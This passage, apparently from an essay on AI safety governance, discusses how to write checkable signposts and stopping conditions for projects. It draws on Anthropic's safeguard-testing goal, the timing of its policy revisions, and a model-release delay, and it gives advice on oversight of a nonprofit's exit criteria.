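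One of Anthropic's safety goals is a reasonable model for such an entry. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a system that finds at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme. It stated moderate confidence. In October it reported success, based on its own assessment, and archived the original wording, so readers can still see what it had promised.

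Signposts should trigger reviews in addition to the scheduled ones. The history of the RSP shows the harm a late review can do. Anthropic had already admitted in October 2024 that its tests couldn't reliably show how far a model was from a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Painter raised his doubts four months later, and in May 2025 the company had to act without a clear result. It replaced the policy nine months later. Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change for about a year, thinks the old version was distorting the company's safety work every day. A rule that two unclear results in a row would trigger a review might have led to the change sooner.

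The most useful entry lists the conditions for ending the project, which also makes it the hardest to write. The nonprofit might decide in January 2027 that it will stop if, by March 2028, no testing team has run the audit on an unreleased model and no regulator has asked for it. Someone outside the team can check both conditions. By comparison, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The date is clear, but the company will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory progress.

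The nonprofit's staff will feel the same pressure Karnofsky did. If a tester has run half of the audit on an early version of a model by March 2028, six people with salaries at stake will be tempted to count it. The funder, or a board member whom the project doesn't pay, should therefore decide whether the condition has been met. The funder can also reduce the pressure by agreeing at the start to pay everyone for the remaining nine months of the grant, so they can publish what they learned and look for other work.
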